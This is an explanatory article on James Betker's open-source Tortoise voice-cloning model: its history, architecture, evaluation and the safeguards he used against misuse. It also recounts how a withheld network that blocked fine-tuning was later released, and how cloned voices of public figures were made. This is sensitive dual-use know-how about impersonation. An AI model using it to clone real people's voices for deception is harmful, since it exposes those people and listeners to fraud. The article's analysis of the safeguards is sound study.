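# Tortoise TTS: James Betker's open voice-cloning model and its misuse safeguards

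## How one programmer came to build Tortoise

Tortoise is a text-to-speech program, which turns written text into spoken audio. James Betker, a programmer in Colorado, built it in his spare time on computers in his basement and released it in 2022. A user supplies a few short recordings of someone speaking, and the program reads new text in an imitation of that voice. Two to four recordings are enough, according to Betker's *TorToiSe Architectural Design Doc* (2022). In the model card, a page describing the release, Betker (*TorToiSe*, 2022) noted that the program copies not only pitch and tone from these recordings but also speaking speed, a lisp or stutter, background noise and echo.

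Anyone with an Nvidia graphics card could download the program and run it at home. That was unusual at the time because many of the best speech systems were closed, and their makers had published only a few samples. Betker wrote that the project drew more praise than he had expected. A later snapshot of its page on the code-sharing site GitHub, in ecosyste.ms' *tortoise-tts*, shows about 14,500 stars (users' bookmarks) and about 2,000 forks (users' own copies of the code). These counts measure interest in the project more than the quality of its voices.

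### Spectrograms, tokens and weights

Most text-to-speech systems work in stages. In *Voice Cloning*, Azzuni and El Saddik (2025) distinguish a front end that analyses the text, an acoustic model that predicts what the speech should sound like, and a vocoder that produces the sound wave. The acoustic model often passes the vocoder a mel spectrogram, a compact picture of sound that shows how much energy each pitch band carries over time. At the sampling rate Tortoise mostly uses, a recording holds about 22,000 numbers per second. A typical mel spectrogram has one column for every 256 of those numbers, or about 86 columns per second, and keeps most of the information.

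Tortoise compresses speech further, into tokens. Each token is one of 8,192 whole-number codes and stands for roughly a twentieth of a second of sound. A network can then predict each token from those before it, much as a language model does with words.

Training such a network produces a very large set of numbers, called its weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the training data or the developer's help, so releasing the weights matters more than releasing a paper.

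There are two main ways to make a speech model imitate a particular person. Fine-tuning trains the finished model further on recordings of that speaker. Zero-shot cloning keeps the model's weights unchanged. Azzuni and El Saddik describe an extra module that extracts the character of a voice from a short clip and passes it to the model when it is used. Tortoise has this ability built in, so a user needs only a few clips to add a new voice, with no training.

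Voice clones from good recent systems are hard to recognize by ear. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment with a commercial system in which listeners judged the clone and the real speaker to be the same person about 80% of the time. They correctly identified whether a voice was AI-generated only about 60% of the time. Tortoise is several years older than that experiment, so these figures do not apply to it.

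### An idea from image generation

Betker worked on images before he turned to speech. At the start of 2020, he recalled on his blog, he tried on a whim to make some old videos of analogue-television quality look modern. The hobby grew into two years of work on networks that sharpen or generate images.

Betker later described Tortoise in a paper, *Better speech synthesis through scaling* (2023), which contrasted speech research with image research. He argued that speech researchers had largely confined themselves to efficient models and small data sets because they wanted systems cheap enough to serve many users, lacked very large collections of transcribed speech, and had trouble enlarging the kind of network they usually used. Image researchers had cared more about the quality of the result than about how long it took, and large amounts of computing power and data had transformed their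 field.

This accurately describes much of speech research. For example, Luo, Tan and colleagues (2021) used an automatic search in *LightSpeech* to find designs small and fast enough for mobile phones. LJSpeech, a popular data set for training small models, holds about 24 hours of a single voice. But *A Survey on Neural Speech Synthesis* (2021) ranks high quality as the field's most important goal and efficiency as the next, so Betker was not alone in wanting speech to sound good. More specifically, he thought general-purpose networks, with far more data and no concern for speed, would reach that goal sooner than designs made for audio.

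He took two ideas from image generation. The first came from DALL-E, which OpenAI presented in 2021. DALL-E represents a picture as a string of tokens. An autoregressive model, which produces a sequence one token at a time, learns to continue a written caption with the tokens of a matching picture. The system generates many candidates for each caption. In a step called re-ranking, a second model, CLIP, scores how well each candidate fits the caption, and the system keeps only the best.

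The second idea was diffusion, in which a model starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each of many steps until a clean image or spectrogram remains. These models are very good at restoring detail to a coarse original, but they are slow. According to Betker, the usual kind also needs the size of its output in advance, so it cannot match each stretch of sound to its text on its own.

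Betker planned to combine an autoregressive model with a diffusion model so that each would make up for the other's weaknesses. He blamed DALL-E's blurry pictures on the network that turned tokens back into pixels. In his design, the autoregressive model would translate text into speech tokens, a task it does well, and the diffusion model would then restore the detail that the tokens had lost.

Betker built Tortoise alone, without any involvement from Google, his employer at the time. After he left for OpenAI, Betker (2022), in *I've Joined OpenAI*, listed what Tortoise owed to that company's publications: the training settings for three of its networks, the design of the autoregressive model, the way the token networks fit together, and much of the diffusion code. He lacked the computing power to find the settings himself and called the project a "non-starter" without them. He also used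 a ready-made vocoder from other researchers. A single hobbyist could build Tortoise in 2022 partly because a well-funded laboratory had already run the expensive experiments and published the results.

### From Triforce to version 2

Betker (2021) set out the plan in *Triforce* on 3 November 2021, describing a recipe of three separately trained networks. He made no claim to novelty, calling it "pretty much OpenAI's DALL E with a diffusion upsampler attached". He predicted that his speech version would be slow and "ungodly large" but would beat every earlier text-to-speech model. He wanted something people would enjoy listening to, good enough to read audiobooks or stand in for a voice actor.

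Much of the early speech was good, but the autoregressive model regularly got stuck and dragged out a single syllable. Betker tried other ways of generating the tokens before he settled on a fourth network, a speech counterpart of CLIP, to pick out the good candidates. The name Triforce no longer fitted a system with four networks, and on 3 February 2022 Betker introduced it as Tortoise in *DALL E for TTS* (2022).

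Betker was naming his speech projects after plants and animals of the Mojave Desert, and he jokingly called this one Tortoise because it was "insanely slow". On a K80, an older Nvidia card, a medium-sized sentence took about two minutes. Later project instructions, reproduced on ecosyste.ms, list a much shorter generation time of 0.25 to 0.3 times the length of the speech, or about three seconds for ten seconds of audio.

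The February release contained code but no weights. Betker released those on 10 March. In *Tortoise TTS Update* (2022), he announced a script that downloaded them automatically and a notebook for running the system on Google's machines. He was happy with the rhythm and intonation but called the audio quality "subpar". He blamed the diffusion model, which he would have to retrain from scratch. In early April, Betker (2022) reported that he was restructuring the model to work entirely with spectrograms.

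Version 2 followed in late April, along with the design document. By then the system had five networks. Three updates came in quick succession, and a copy of the instructions that Serhii Kucherenko uploaded to the model-hosting site Hugging Face preserves their dates:

- 2 May (version 2.1): randomly generated voices that belong to no real person, and support for users' own trained models.
- 5 May (version 2.2): more voices from the training data, and a way to set the mood of a sentence with bracketed words that the program does not speak aloud.
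- 12 May (version 2.3): a larger scoring model.

In the same instructions, Betker wrote that of the voices included with the program, those from the training data "perform far better than the others", and he recommended them to anyone who wanted high-quality speech. So the zero-shot imitations that made Tortoise known were of lower quality than the voices it had been trained on.

Betker released the paper last. The manuscript is dated July 2022, but he didn't post it to the preprint server arXiv until May 2023, more than a year after version 2. Early users had to rely on the blog, the code and the model card.

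### The machine in the basement

Betker trained Tortoise on a single server with eight RTX 3090s, graphics cards that Nvidia sold to gamers. In the model card, he priced the computer at about $15,000. Betker (2022) wrote in *My deep learning rig* that eight of Nvidia's A6000 workstation cards would have cost him around $40,000, more than he had paid for both of his servers together. The two were nearly identical, so a price under $20,000 each is plausible, which is roughly consistent with the model card.

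Betker funded the first server by renting out the second, which had seven cards, through an online marketplace. The income covered electricity, repairs and upgrades. Both machines stood in the utility room of his basement, where the temperature regularly reached 100°F. He eventually walled them in with cinder blocks and sheet metal and used pumps to draw out the hot air. An electrician installed two 240-volt circuits. The price of one computer therefore understates what the project took, because it leaves out the second server, the wiring and Betker's own labour.

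Betker put eight graphics cards in one machine because large models need their cards to exchange data constantly during training. Ordinary network links between servers are too slow for that, and he could not afford fast ones. His budget also limited how far he took the project. He wrote in the model card that version 2 was about as good as he could make it with his resources, although he saw no reason why a much larger model would not do better.

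### Fifty thousand hours of speech

Betker also bet on data. He started with two public collections of transcribed speech, LibriTTS and HiFiTTS, which together hold 896 hours, and added 49,000 hours that he scraped from the internet.

According to his paper, Betker made training examples by using software to split raw recordings wherever there was half a second of silence, then keeping the pieces that lasted between 5 and 20 seconds. He then used classifiers he had trained to remove clips with background noise, music, echo, several people talking at once, or poor sound quality, as in telephone calls. He stopped scraping audio when he ran short of disk space.

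The clips still needed transcripts. In January 2022, Betker had about 30,000 hours of speech, and he calculated in *Batch speech transcription with ocotillo* (2022) that a commercial service would charge $40,000 to transcribe it. He instead wrote a small program called ocotillo around wav2vec 2.0, a free speech-recognition model from Facebook. Three of his graphics cards finished the job in under four days, each transcribing more than 100 hours of speech per hour. Speech recognisers generally leave out punctuation, but a system that learns to read aloud needs it, because commas, quotation marks and exclamation marks affect how a person says a sentence. Betker therefore fine-tuned the recogniser on the two public collections to add punctuation.

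The collection changed considerably over time. In February 2022 he reported about 18 million clips with an average length of about 4 seconds, or about 20,000 hours in total, well under half the final figure. This is also less than the 30,000 hours he had transcribed two weeks earlier. Rounding cannot explain the gap, because 30,000 hours would require an average of 6 seconds per clip. Perhaps the first models used only part of the material. In February he also kept only clips of 2 to 12 seconds, which rules out the 20-second clips in the paper, so it seems he recut much of the audio rather than just adding to the old set.

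His accounts disagree on other points. On a page of sample recordings, he wrote that Tortoise learned from "millions of hours" of speech. Nothing else he wrote supports that figure, and he may have meant millions of clips. He gave the training time as several months in the model card and one year in the paper. Both could be true if the year includes earlier versions and failed attempts, since fewer than six months separate the Triforce post from version 2.

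The earlier posts list the sources as mainly audiobooks, podcasts and YouTube, but the paper omits YouTube. Betker acknowledged in February that not all the recordings had permissive licences and said this was why he was not releasing the data. The code is free for anyone to use and modify under the Apache 2.0 licence.

Betker warned in the model card that Tortoise would be "particularly poor" at the voices of minorities and of people with strong accents, because audiobooks dominated the training data and he had made no effort to balance it. He published no measurements, so the size of the problem is unknown, but his warning fits what others have found. Sun and colleagues report that speech models tend to drift towards the average of the voices in their training data and can produce irregular accents on words that are rare in that data.

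## How Tortoise turns text and voice samples into speech

The finished version of Tortoise runs four networks in sequence to read a sentence aloud. An autoregressive model generates many candidate sequences of speech tokens, and a scoring model, CLVP, picks the one that best fits the text. A diffusion decoder turns that sequence into a mel spectrogram, and a vocoder turns the spectrogram into a sound wave. Betker needed a fifth network, the VQVAE, only to create the speech tokens for training.

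### How the VQVAE turns speech into tokens

The VQVAE (vector-quantized variational autoencoder) has an encoder that compresses a mel spectrogram and a decoder that rebuilds it. The encoder reduces every four columns of the spectrogram to one vector, z. The network then replaces z with the nearest of 8,192 vectors in a learned codebook:

$$k = \arg\min_{j} \lVert z - e_j \rVert^2, \qquad j = 1, \dots, 8192$$

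Here e_j is the j-th vector in the codebook, and k is the speech token. Betker followed the original VQVAE in this and gave each codebook vector 256 dimensions. Training reduces the squared error between the original and rebuilt spectrograms. An additional penalty keeps the encoder's vectors close to the codebook entries that replace them.

The VQVAE's tokens are a heavily compressed form of the audio. A ten-second clip at 22,050 numbers per second holds 220,500 numbers. Its spectrogram has one column for every 256 of them, or about 861 columns, and the VQVAE reduces these fourfold to about 215 tokens, or 21.5 per second. Each token has 8,192 possible values, so it carries at most 13 bits, and the whole clip takes about 2,800 bits, compared with 3.5 million for an ordinary 16-bit recording at the same sampling rate.

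At this rate, according to the *TorToiSe Architectural Design Doc*, the speech sequence is only about twice as long as the text, which is short enough for a standard language-model design. But the tokens lose so much detail that speech decoded directly from them is "nearly unintelligible".

Users can run Tortoise without the VQVAE because their reference clips enter the system as spectrograms and the diffusion decoder replaces the VQVAE's decoder. An early copy of Betker's program on Hugging Face downloads six model files, none of which is the VQVAE. Fine-tuning the autoregressive model does require the VQVAE, to turn new recordings into tokens.

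### A voice as an average

A small encoder reduces each reference clip to a vector, and the program averages the vectors of all the clips. The autoregressive model and the diffusion decoder have separate encoders, so Tortoise computes two vectors for each voice.

Betker trained the encoders to capture a voice by giving the autoregressive model two other clips of the same person alongside each text and its recording. Those clips generally contained different words from the recording, so they could help the model predict it mainly through what they had in common with it, such as the speaker's tone and rhythm.

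Betker wrote that each encoder also averages its output over the length of the clip. But in the copy of Tortoise that Coqui, a speech-software company, added to its own library, the autoregressive model's encoder keeps only the first position of its output. This may matter little, because the encoder's self-attention layers combine information from the whole clip at every position.

In the model card, *TorToiSe*, Betker recommended at least three clips of about ten seconds each, without music, echo or telephone sound, and in the style the user wants to hear. From each clip, the early code on Hugging Face uses only a random six-second stretch for the autoregressive model and the first 4.3 seconds for the diffusion decoder. A user with one long recording is therefore better off cutting it into several clips.

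Averaging also lets Tortoise blend voices, so clips of two people produce a voice somewhere between them. For the random voices in version 2.1, two small extra networks generate the vectors without any recording, as Coqui's *Source code for TTS.tts.models.tortoise* shows.

### Sampling many versions of a sentence

The autoregressive model follows the design of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It has 30 layers and 420 million parameters (weights), compared with 1.5 billion for the largest GPT-2 and 12 billion for DALL-E. Betker first tried separate networks for reading the text and producing the speech, but had trouble training that design at larger sizes, as he explained in the *TorToiSe Architectural Design Doc*.

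He instead put everything into a single sequence: first the voice vector, then the text, then the speech tokens. The text has tokens of its own, drawn from a vocabulary of 256 characters and common letter groups. If v is the voice vector, t the text and s₁ to sₙ the speech tokens, the model assigns a speech sequence the probability

$$p(s_1, \dots, s_n \mid v, t) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(s_i \mid v, t, s_1, \dots, s_{i-1})$$

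Training makes the tokens of the real recording more probable. Betker saved computing power by using only clips shorter than six seconds for the first half of training, then used clips of up to 27 seconds. Finally, he fine-tuned the model on the two clean public collections, LibriTTS and HiFiTTS.

The trained model gives a probability for every possible next token, and the program must choose one. With Tortoise, taking the most likely token each time produced a long "uhhhhhhhhhh" or silence more often than not. So did beam search, a common refinement that keeps track of several likely sequences at once.

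Betker therefore used nucleus sampling, which draws the next token at random from the smallest group of tokens that together hold 80% of the probability. He also penalized repeated tokens. Even so, some samples got stuck on a sound, like one in *DALL E for TTS* that begins "three pigs went to the" and ends in a drawn-out "paaaa". This is probably because each token depends on those before it, so once a sound has gone on too long, the most likely next token is one that continues it.

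Re-ranking works around the problem without fixing it. If a third of all samples are faulty and the faults are independent, five samples will all be faulty only about once in 243 attempts. The system then needs a reliable way to recognize a good one.

### How CLVP picks a candidate

CLVP (Contrastive Language-Voice Pretraining) does for speech what CLIP does for images. One encoder turns the text into a vector, and another turns a candidate's speech tokens into a vector of the same size. The program scales both to length 1, and their dot product measures how well the candidate matches the text.

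In training, CLVP receives a batch of N texts with their N recordings. Let uᵢ be the vector of text i, wⱼ the vector of recording j, and τ a scale factor that the network learns. The score of each pair is

$$S_{ij} = e^{\tau}\, u_i \cdot w_j$$

and the code in Coqui's copy minimizes

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left[ \log \frac{e^{S_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{S_{ij}}} + \log \frac{e^{S_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{S_{ji}}} \right]$$

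The first term rewards CLVP for matching each text to its own recording among all N, and the second for matching each recording to its own text. Betker used batches of 1,024, so CLVP had to distinguish each correct match from 1,023 wrong ones.

CLVP scores tokens, not sound. The program can therefore compare hundreds of candidates and run the slow diffusion decoder only on the winner.

Descriptions of CLVP's size differ because Betker replaced the first model with a larger one in version 2.3. The design document describes the first, which has 12 layers in each encoder, a width of 512 and 67 million parameters. The paper gives 20 layers and a width of 768, so it evidently describes the larger model. Hugging Face's *CLVP* (2023), which documents a later copy, gives the same dimensions as the paper.

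For a short time Tortoise had a second scoring model, CVVP, which measured how well each candidate's voice matched the reference clips. Users could set the weight of each score. Betker wrote in the design document that CVVP's contribution was minor, though he believed he could hear it. He removed it in version 2.4, on 17 May 2022, after finding that it made no appreciable difference. Since then, Tortoise has selected candidates only by how well they fit the text.

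### Restoring the sound

The diffusion decoder has 292 million parameters. At each step, it estimates the noise in the current spectrogram, and the program removes part of that noise. The voice vector and the autoregressive model's output guide the process.

Betker's first decoder, in the February 2022 release, generated the sound wave directly. He listed its faults in *Improving Diffusion Models for TTS* (2022). It produced only 11,000 samples per second of audio, and even then he had to train it on short clips that gave it little context. It was also shallow and received little information about the voice. In March he switched to generating mel spectrograms and used a ready-made vocoder to turn them into sound. The spectrograms were small enough for him to abandon the U-Net, the usual diffusion design, which shrinks its input and enlarges it again. In small trial models, a flat stack of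 layers had about 20% lower loss than the U-Net.

To make the output follow the text and voice more closely, Tortoise uses guidance. At each step the decoder makes two estimates of the noise, one with the steering information and one without it. The program combines them:

$$\hat{\epsilon} = (1 + k)\,\epsilon_{\text{with}} - k\,\epsilon_{\text{without}}$$

Both the paper and the code set k to 2, so the result is three times the steered estimate minus twice the unsteered one. This exaggerates the effect of the steering information. A higher k exaggerates it further, because the formula subtracts the unsteered estimate. A comment in the code on Hugging Face wrongly describes a higher k as making that estimate dominant. Betker withheld the steering information in 15% of the training examples so that the decoder would learn to work without it.

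The paper recommends 64 steps, or 128 runs of the decoder. The presets in the early code all use other values, from 16 to 1,024 steps, although according to a code comment, going above 250 brings no noticeable improvement.

### Training on activations

Betker first trained the diffusion decoder to turn speech tokens into spectrograms. Once it stopped improving, he fine-tuned it to use the activations of the autoregressive model's last layer instead of the tokens. These activations are the numbers the model computes just before it predicts a token. Betker credited this change with the largest gain in the quality of the decoder's output.

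The activations contain far more information than the tokens. A token identifies one of 8,192 codebook entries, while the activations give 1,024 numbers for each position. They also reflect the text, the voice and all the earlier speech tokens. A decoder that receives only tokens has to fill in details the VQVAE discarded. With activations, it can also use information about the intended words.

This makes both training and use require more computation. Each training step must run the autoregressive model as well as the decoder. When a user generates speech, the program runs the autoregressive model once more on the selected candidate to obtain its activations.

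Betker published no measurements of the gain, and he suspected that part of it might disappear if the decoder received the text directly. The idea is plausible, but the only evidence for it is Betker's judgement of his own experiments.

The last network is the ready-made vocoder, UnivNet. Betker chose it because it was fast and worked well on voices outside its training data. UnivNet produces 24,000 numbers for each second of audio, but the speech tokens come from audio with 22,050 per second, so the diffusion decoder must convert between the two rates. In the ten-second example, the decoder turns 215 positions into about 936 spectrogram columns, from which UnivNet produces about 240,000 numbers.

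### How good the speech is

Betker's paper does not establish his conclusion that Tortoise "outperforms all previous TTS models in realism". It contains no table of results and no listening test. Betker instead refers readers to a page of Tortoise samples beside those of other systems and to measurements he designed himself.

He had reasons for avoiding listening tests. On the page for his measurement package, PyPI's *TTS Scores*, he argued that they are slow and expensive and cannot track a model's progress during training. The package offers three scores:

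- The CLVP score measures how well a recording matches its text.
- The CLVP Fréchet distance compares CLVP's internal outputs for a set of generated recordings with those for real speech.
- The intelligibility score measures how much harder generated speech is for a speech recognizer to transcribe than real speech.

Two of the three scores rely on CLVP, which makes them less reliable for judging Tortoise because the system already uses a CLVP model to select its output. A high score may partly reflect that selection. The package's CLVP takes recordings instead of tokens, so it may be a separate network, but the two have the same purpose and probably similar weaknesses. According to the model card, Betker also chose Tortoise's default settings by generating thousands of clips and scoring their realism and intelligibility. If he used these same scores, they are even less independent as evidence.

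Better evidence came three years later in *TTSDS2* (Minixhofer, Klejch and Bell, 2025), for which 200 native English speakers rated 20 open voice-cloning systems released between 2022 and 2024. The material included audiobooks, noisy recordings, YouTube videos and children's speech. On a five-point scale, listeners gave Tortoise 3.22 for naturalness, compared with 3.70 for real speech and 3.41 for the best system. Tortoise ranked sixth, and its margin of error overlaps with the leader's. XTTS, a later system based on Tortoise's design, scored 2.77.

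Tortoise was good at producing natural speech but much less successful at imitating the speaker. It ranked thirteenth for similarity with a score of 2.73, while two real recordings of the same person scored 4.37. The test may have put it at a disadvantage, since each system received only one reference clip and some clips were noisy, contrary to Betker's advice. Still, the gap is large and consistent with his remark that voices from the training data sound better than new ones.

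The test cannot show whether Tortoise was the most realistic system when it came out, because it excluded closed systems and everything released before 2022. But Tortoise's naturalness score was close to those of newer systems, which supports Betker's claim better than his own evidence does.

### Speed and known faults

Tortoise was slow mainly because it did so much work that it then threw away. With the early "standard" preset, a ten-second sentence requires 256 candidates of about 215 tokens each, or 55,000 tokens, and the program keeps one candidate. The diffusion decoder then runs 256 times. Later presets in Coqui's version use far fewer candidates:

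| Preset | Early code: candidates | Early code: diffusion steps | Coqui: candidates | Coqui: diffusion steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultra-fast | 32 | 16 | 16 | 10 |
| Fast | 96 | 32 | 5 | 50 |
| Standard | 256 | 128 | 5 | 200 |
| High quality | 512 | 1,024 | 256 | 400 |

Tortoise originally took minutes to generate a sentence. According to later instructions on ecosyste.ms, it can generate speech in less time than the speech takes to play, using a graphics card with 4 GB of memory. With streaming, which plays the first part of the audio while the program generates the rest, the delay is less than half a second. To speed up the program, the instructions recommend lower-precision arithmetic, a cache that avoids repeating calculations for earlier tokens, and DeepSpeed, a software library for running large models. They do not name the card or preset used for the new figures, so it is unclear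 how much of the improvement came from better software.

Betker ended his paper with a list of things he would change, several of which concern length. The autoregressive model has a fixed set of positions, which limits it to 604 speech tokens, or about 28 seconds. A different way of encoding position would remove the limit. Betker trained CLVP on clips no longer than 13 seconds, which he thought was why it ranked longer candidates less well. For long texts, Tortoise's reading script generates one sentence at a time and joins the results, and users can regenerate any sentence that goes wrong.

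He also wanted to train CLVP on larger batches and give the VQVAE's codebook vectors fewer dimensions, which he said had produced drastic improvements in experiments. He called it a poor decision to leave feed-forward blocks, a standard part of transformer networks, out of the diffusion decoder. Using one sampling rate throughout would remove the conversion before the vocoder.

Finally, Betker recommended more data and longer training. The autoregressive model performed about equally well on its training data and on recordings it had not seen, which suggests it had not begun to memorize its examples. He took this as a sign that a larger model would do better.

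## What Betker released and withheld to limit misuse

Betker released everything needed to run Tortoise but withheld some of what people would need to train it. His original reasons were practical and legal, rather than concern about misuse. In his instructions for the March 2022 release, he answered "How do I train this?" with "Frankly - you don't." He explained that training had taken up most of six graphics cards for about half a year, and that copyright prevented him from sharing the recordings. He still offered to help anyone who wanted to try.

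By late April Betker was more worried. He wrote in the model card, *TorToiSe*, that version 2 worked "considerably better than I had planned" and that he had begun to wonder whether the project was ethically unsound. He released version 2 anyway, with a detector for its output, but withheld the training details for the time being.

| Part of the project | Status |
|---|---|
| Code for running the model | Public by March 2022 |
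| Weights for running the model | Public from March 2022 |
| Ready-made voices, with reference clips | Public from March 2022 |
| Description of the design | Public from April 2022 |
| Tortoise-detect, the detector | Public from April 2022 |
| Training recordings | Not released, because of copyright |
| Training settings | Withheld in April 2022, later published in Betker's paper |
| VQVAE weights | Withheld to prevent fine-tuning |

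### Five reasons for going ahead

The model card lists Betker's reasons for releasing Tortoise despite his doubts:

1. Tortoise is mainly good at reading books and poetry, and other kinds of speech do not work well.
2. The training data contain no voices of public figures, and Tortoise's imitations of them would not fool most people.
3. A larger model and data set could probably remove both limits, so he was withholding the training details "pending community feedback".
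4. He was also releasing a detector.
5. If a "tinkerer" with a bachelor's degree and a $15,000 computer could build this, any motivated company or state could too, and he wanted everyone to know what the technology could do.

The limit to books and poetry offers little protection, because a fraudulent voice message is also a prepared text read aloud. The limit was also looser than it sounds. Betker had noted in March that Tortoise read poetry remarkably well although he had never trained it on any. It also sounded fairly natural in Minixhofer and colleagues' listening test, which went well beyond audiobooks.

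Nobody outside the project can check the claim about public figures in the training data, because Betker never released the recordings. His main sources were podcasts and audiobooks, where well-known people appear, and none of the filters he described in his paper screened for the speaker's identity.

Betker's claim that the imitations would not fool most people seems at odds with the voices he packaged with the program. A script in Betker (2022), *TorToiSe text-to-speech*, lists folders named "deniro", "freeman", "halle", "jlaw" and "weaver", apparently after the actors Robert De Niro, Morgan Freeman, Halle Berry, Jennifer Lawrence and Sigourney Weaver. The same script titles the page of sample recordings "These words were never spoken." The model card states that users will be familiar with many of the voices, and it recommends YouTube interviews as a source of clips for new ones.

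So Betker expected people to recognize the voices, but not necessarily to be deceived by them. An audience can recognize whom an impressionist is imitating without mistaking the impressionist for that person. The listening test supports him, since listeners found Tortoise's clones much less like the speaker than a second real recording was. His claim is plausible for clones made from a few reference clips, though he published no test of it.

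It does not hold for fine-tuned models. In a Hugging Face discussion titled *unable to load the fine-tuned model*, a user trying a version that Betker had fine-tuned on the LJSpeech voice asked whether more training could teach Tortoise a person's unusual pronunciations. Betker replied that fine-tuning was so effective that about an hour of recordings was enough to reproduce anyone's voice almost perfectly. He said he had therefore withheld a few of the details needed to do it. An hour of recordings is easiest to find for public figures.

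Fine-tuning also weakened Betker's argument for withholding the training details. He had assumed that overcoming Tortoise's limits would take a larger model and more data, which few people could afford, but fine-tuning required neither.

Some evidence supports the argument that others could build the same thing. In September 2022 the speech company Play.ht announced Peregrine, a model that could clone a voice from less than 30 seconds of audio. OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* dates the company's cloning model, which needs a 15-second sample, to late 2022. But neither model was clearly invented independently, because Betker joined OpenAI in 2022 and believed that Play.ht had used Tortoise.

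Even if Betker was right about companies and states, most of those who might misuse a cloned voice are neither. A petty fraudster could not have built Tortoise but could download it. Betker could also have shown the public what the technology could do by publishing only samples, as closed laboratories did. But releasing the model let independent researchers generate thousands of Tortoise clips and test detectors on them, which samples alone would not have allowed.

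### How one missing file blocked fine-tuning

By early 2023, a draft of Betker's paper had made most of the training details public, including the VQVAE's settings. The main remaining obstacle to fine-tuning was the VQVAE itself, which Betker had withheld. In *Why can't TorToiSe be fine-tuned?*, the pseudonymous developer 152334H quotes Betker's GitHub remark that Tortoise was "extremely potent when fine-tuned" and that withholding this network was his way of "de-weaponizing it, to an extent". 152334H calls the move "surprisingly cunning".

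Anyone could train a new VQVAE to turn recordings into speech tokens, and Betker offered to explain how. But he warned that its tokens would almost certainly not match Tortoise's.

The mismatch arises because the token numbers are arbitrary. The codebook starts as random vectors, and training determines which sounds each one represents. In 152334H's invented example, the original VQVAE turns a short clip into the tokens 39, 3258, 1892 and 8101, while a new one turns the same clip into 2814, 3250, 982 and 5832. Both networks could rebuild the clip equally well.

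If someone shuffled the numbers of all 8,192 codebook entries, the VQVAE would work exactly as before, so nothing in its training favours one numbering over another. The number of possible orderings is

$$8192! \approx 10^{28{,}503}$$

A new network would also divide sounds differently, so its codes would not exactly match the originals even if they were numbered correctly. Tortoise's autoregressive model learned the original codes, so the new ones would be meaningless to it. 152334H concluded that a user with a new VQVAE would have to retrain every part of Tortoise except the vocoder. The original training had taken Betker eight graphics cards and, by his longest estimate, a year.

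Betker therefore withheld the VQVAE's trained weights, which he could do while still publishing the method. This did not affect ordinary users, because Tortoise runs without the VQVAE, but it hindered people who wanted to improve the model for legitimate reasons. For example, Betker had warned that Tortoise would handle strong accents poorly, and fine-tuning on suitable recordings is an obvious way to address that.

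At least one outsider fine-tuned Tortoise while most users could not. Johan Nordberg made the *Lexman Artificial Podcast*, in which Tortoise voiced conversations that OpenAI's GPT-3 wrote between an invented host and well-known guests. Nordberg said the standard model sometimes switched voices in the middle of a sentence. In one clip, Joe Rogan's voice replaced the host's. He fixed this by fine-tuning the model on several hundred hours of Lex Fridman's podcast, which gave him about 200 guests to choose from. That is at most a few hours per person, roughly in line with Betker's estimate.

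The fine-tuned model repeated words at the ends of sentences and imitated people outside the new training data very badly. But it handled conversation between public figures well enough for Nordberg to automate the whole show, so fine-tuning overcame both the limit to books and the limit on famous voices. Nordberg did not explain how he had done it, because he was concerned about malicious use. Betker evidently didn't object to the podcast itself, since the project's later instructions, as copied by ecosyste.ms, recommend it as "a cool application" of Tortoise.

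### Who made the voices of Rogan and Jobs?

In the same GitHub remark, Betker cited a much better-known podcast as proof of what Tortoise could do, writing "That was Tortoise". Play.ht had released the podcast, an imaginary interview of about 20 minutes between Joe Rogan and Steve Jobs, in October 2022, 11 years after Jobs died.

Voicebot's *Synthetic Steve Jobs Interviewed by Deepfake Joe Rogan for AI-Powered Podcast* reported that Play.ht created both voices with Peregrine, its own technology. The newsletter The Batch, in *All Synthetic, All the Time*, called the voices proprietary. Gizmodo's *AI-Generated Joe Rogan Chats Up Steve Jobs Over His Use of LSD* said it was unclear which model the podcast used. The podcast's own introduction credited only "Play.ht's ultra-realistic voices".

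Whether Play.ht built Peregrine on Tortoise remains an open question. Betker may have known more than he wrote, but the quoted remark contains no evidence. Play.ht's *Introducing Peregrine* (2022) describes the model as using the same concept as DALL-E and GPT-2 and as putting expressiveness ahead of computing cost. Syed Hammad, a co-founder of Play.ht, told Gizmodo that it was slow. This description fits Tortoise, whose Apache licence would have allowed a company to build on it, but it also fits any other system designed from the same OpenAI papers. Play.ht called Peregrine its "first model" and did not mention Tortoise.

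The podcast is also an uncertain example of the danger of fine-tuning. According to its introduction, Play.ht used all the recordings of Jobs it could find online, but Hammad said the voice came from "just a few minutes" of noisy speech. If Hammad was right, the Jobs voice does not show what an hour of good recordings can do. Gizmodo heard glitches in the Jobs voice but found the imitation of Rogan surprisingly good. Voicebot pointed out that recordings of Rogan are plentiful.

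### What the delay was worth

In early 2023, 152334H announced in *Why can TorToiSe be fine-tuned?* that the missing component had become public. 152334H also released code for fine-tuning Tortoise.

The restriction had lasted less than a year from the release of version 2. It seems to have stopped most hobbyists, since 152334H had only just written that users were apparently unable to fine-tune the model. But it did little to limit the supply of cloned voices, because an impersonator who could not fine-tune Tortoise could soon turn to Peregrine, which Play.ht opened to everyone as a free trial in September 2022, about five months after version 2 came out. Peregrine was less risky, since a company can refuse a customer or close an account, which nobody can do with a program on a home computer.

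A delay is more useful if people use the time to prepare, and there is little sign that Betker improved his other safeguard, the detector, in the meantime. *Advanced Usage*, a copy of later Tortoise documentation on Hugging Face, repeats his original description of the detector word for word. It also still states that he is withholding the training details, which was no longer true after the paper. The project's front page, in the copy on ecosyste.ms, mentions neither the detector nor the ethical concerns. The delay probably prevented little beyond some casual misuse.

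Neither Betker nor 152334H reported any fraud, harassment or political deception using Tortoise, and no such case appears in the coverage of the Rogan podcast or in the detection studies below. The lack of reports is weak evidence that none occurred, because people who realize a voice is fake usually cannot tell which program made it.

### How well Tortoise-detect works

Tortoise-detect is a small neural network that estimates from a clip's sound wave how likely it is that Tortoise made the clip. Betker's code gives it two categories, Tortoise and real speech. It has no category for the output of other speech programs, so a "not Tortoise" result does not mean that a recording is genuine.

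Betker reported that his detector was 100% accurate on the sample results and reference voices that came with Tortoise. He had generated or selected these clips himself, and he did not say whether he had also used them to train the detector. The reference voices are probably clean recordings, since he advised users to avoid noise, echo and phone calls. The result is therefore little evidence of how well the detector works on compressed files, telephone audio or speech from fine-tuned versions of the model. Betker warned that the detector could be fooled and produce false alarms, and he told users to treat it only as a "strong signal".

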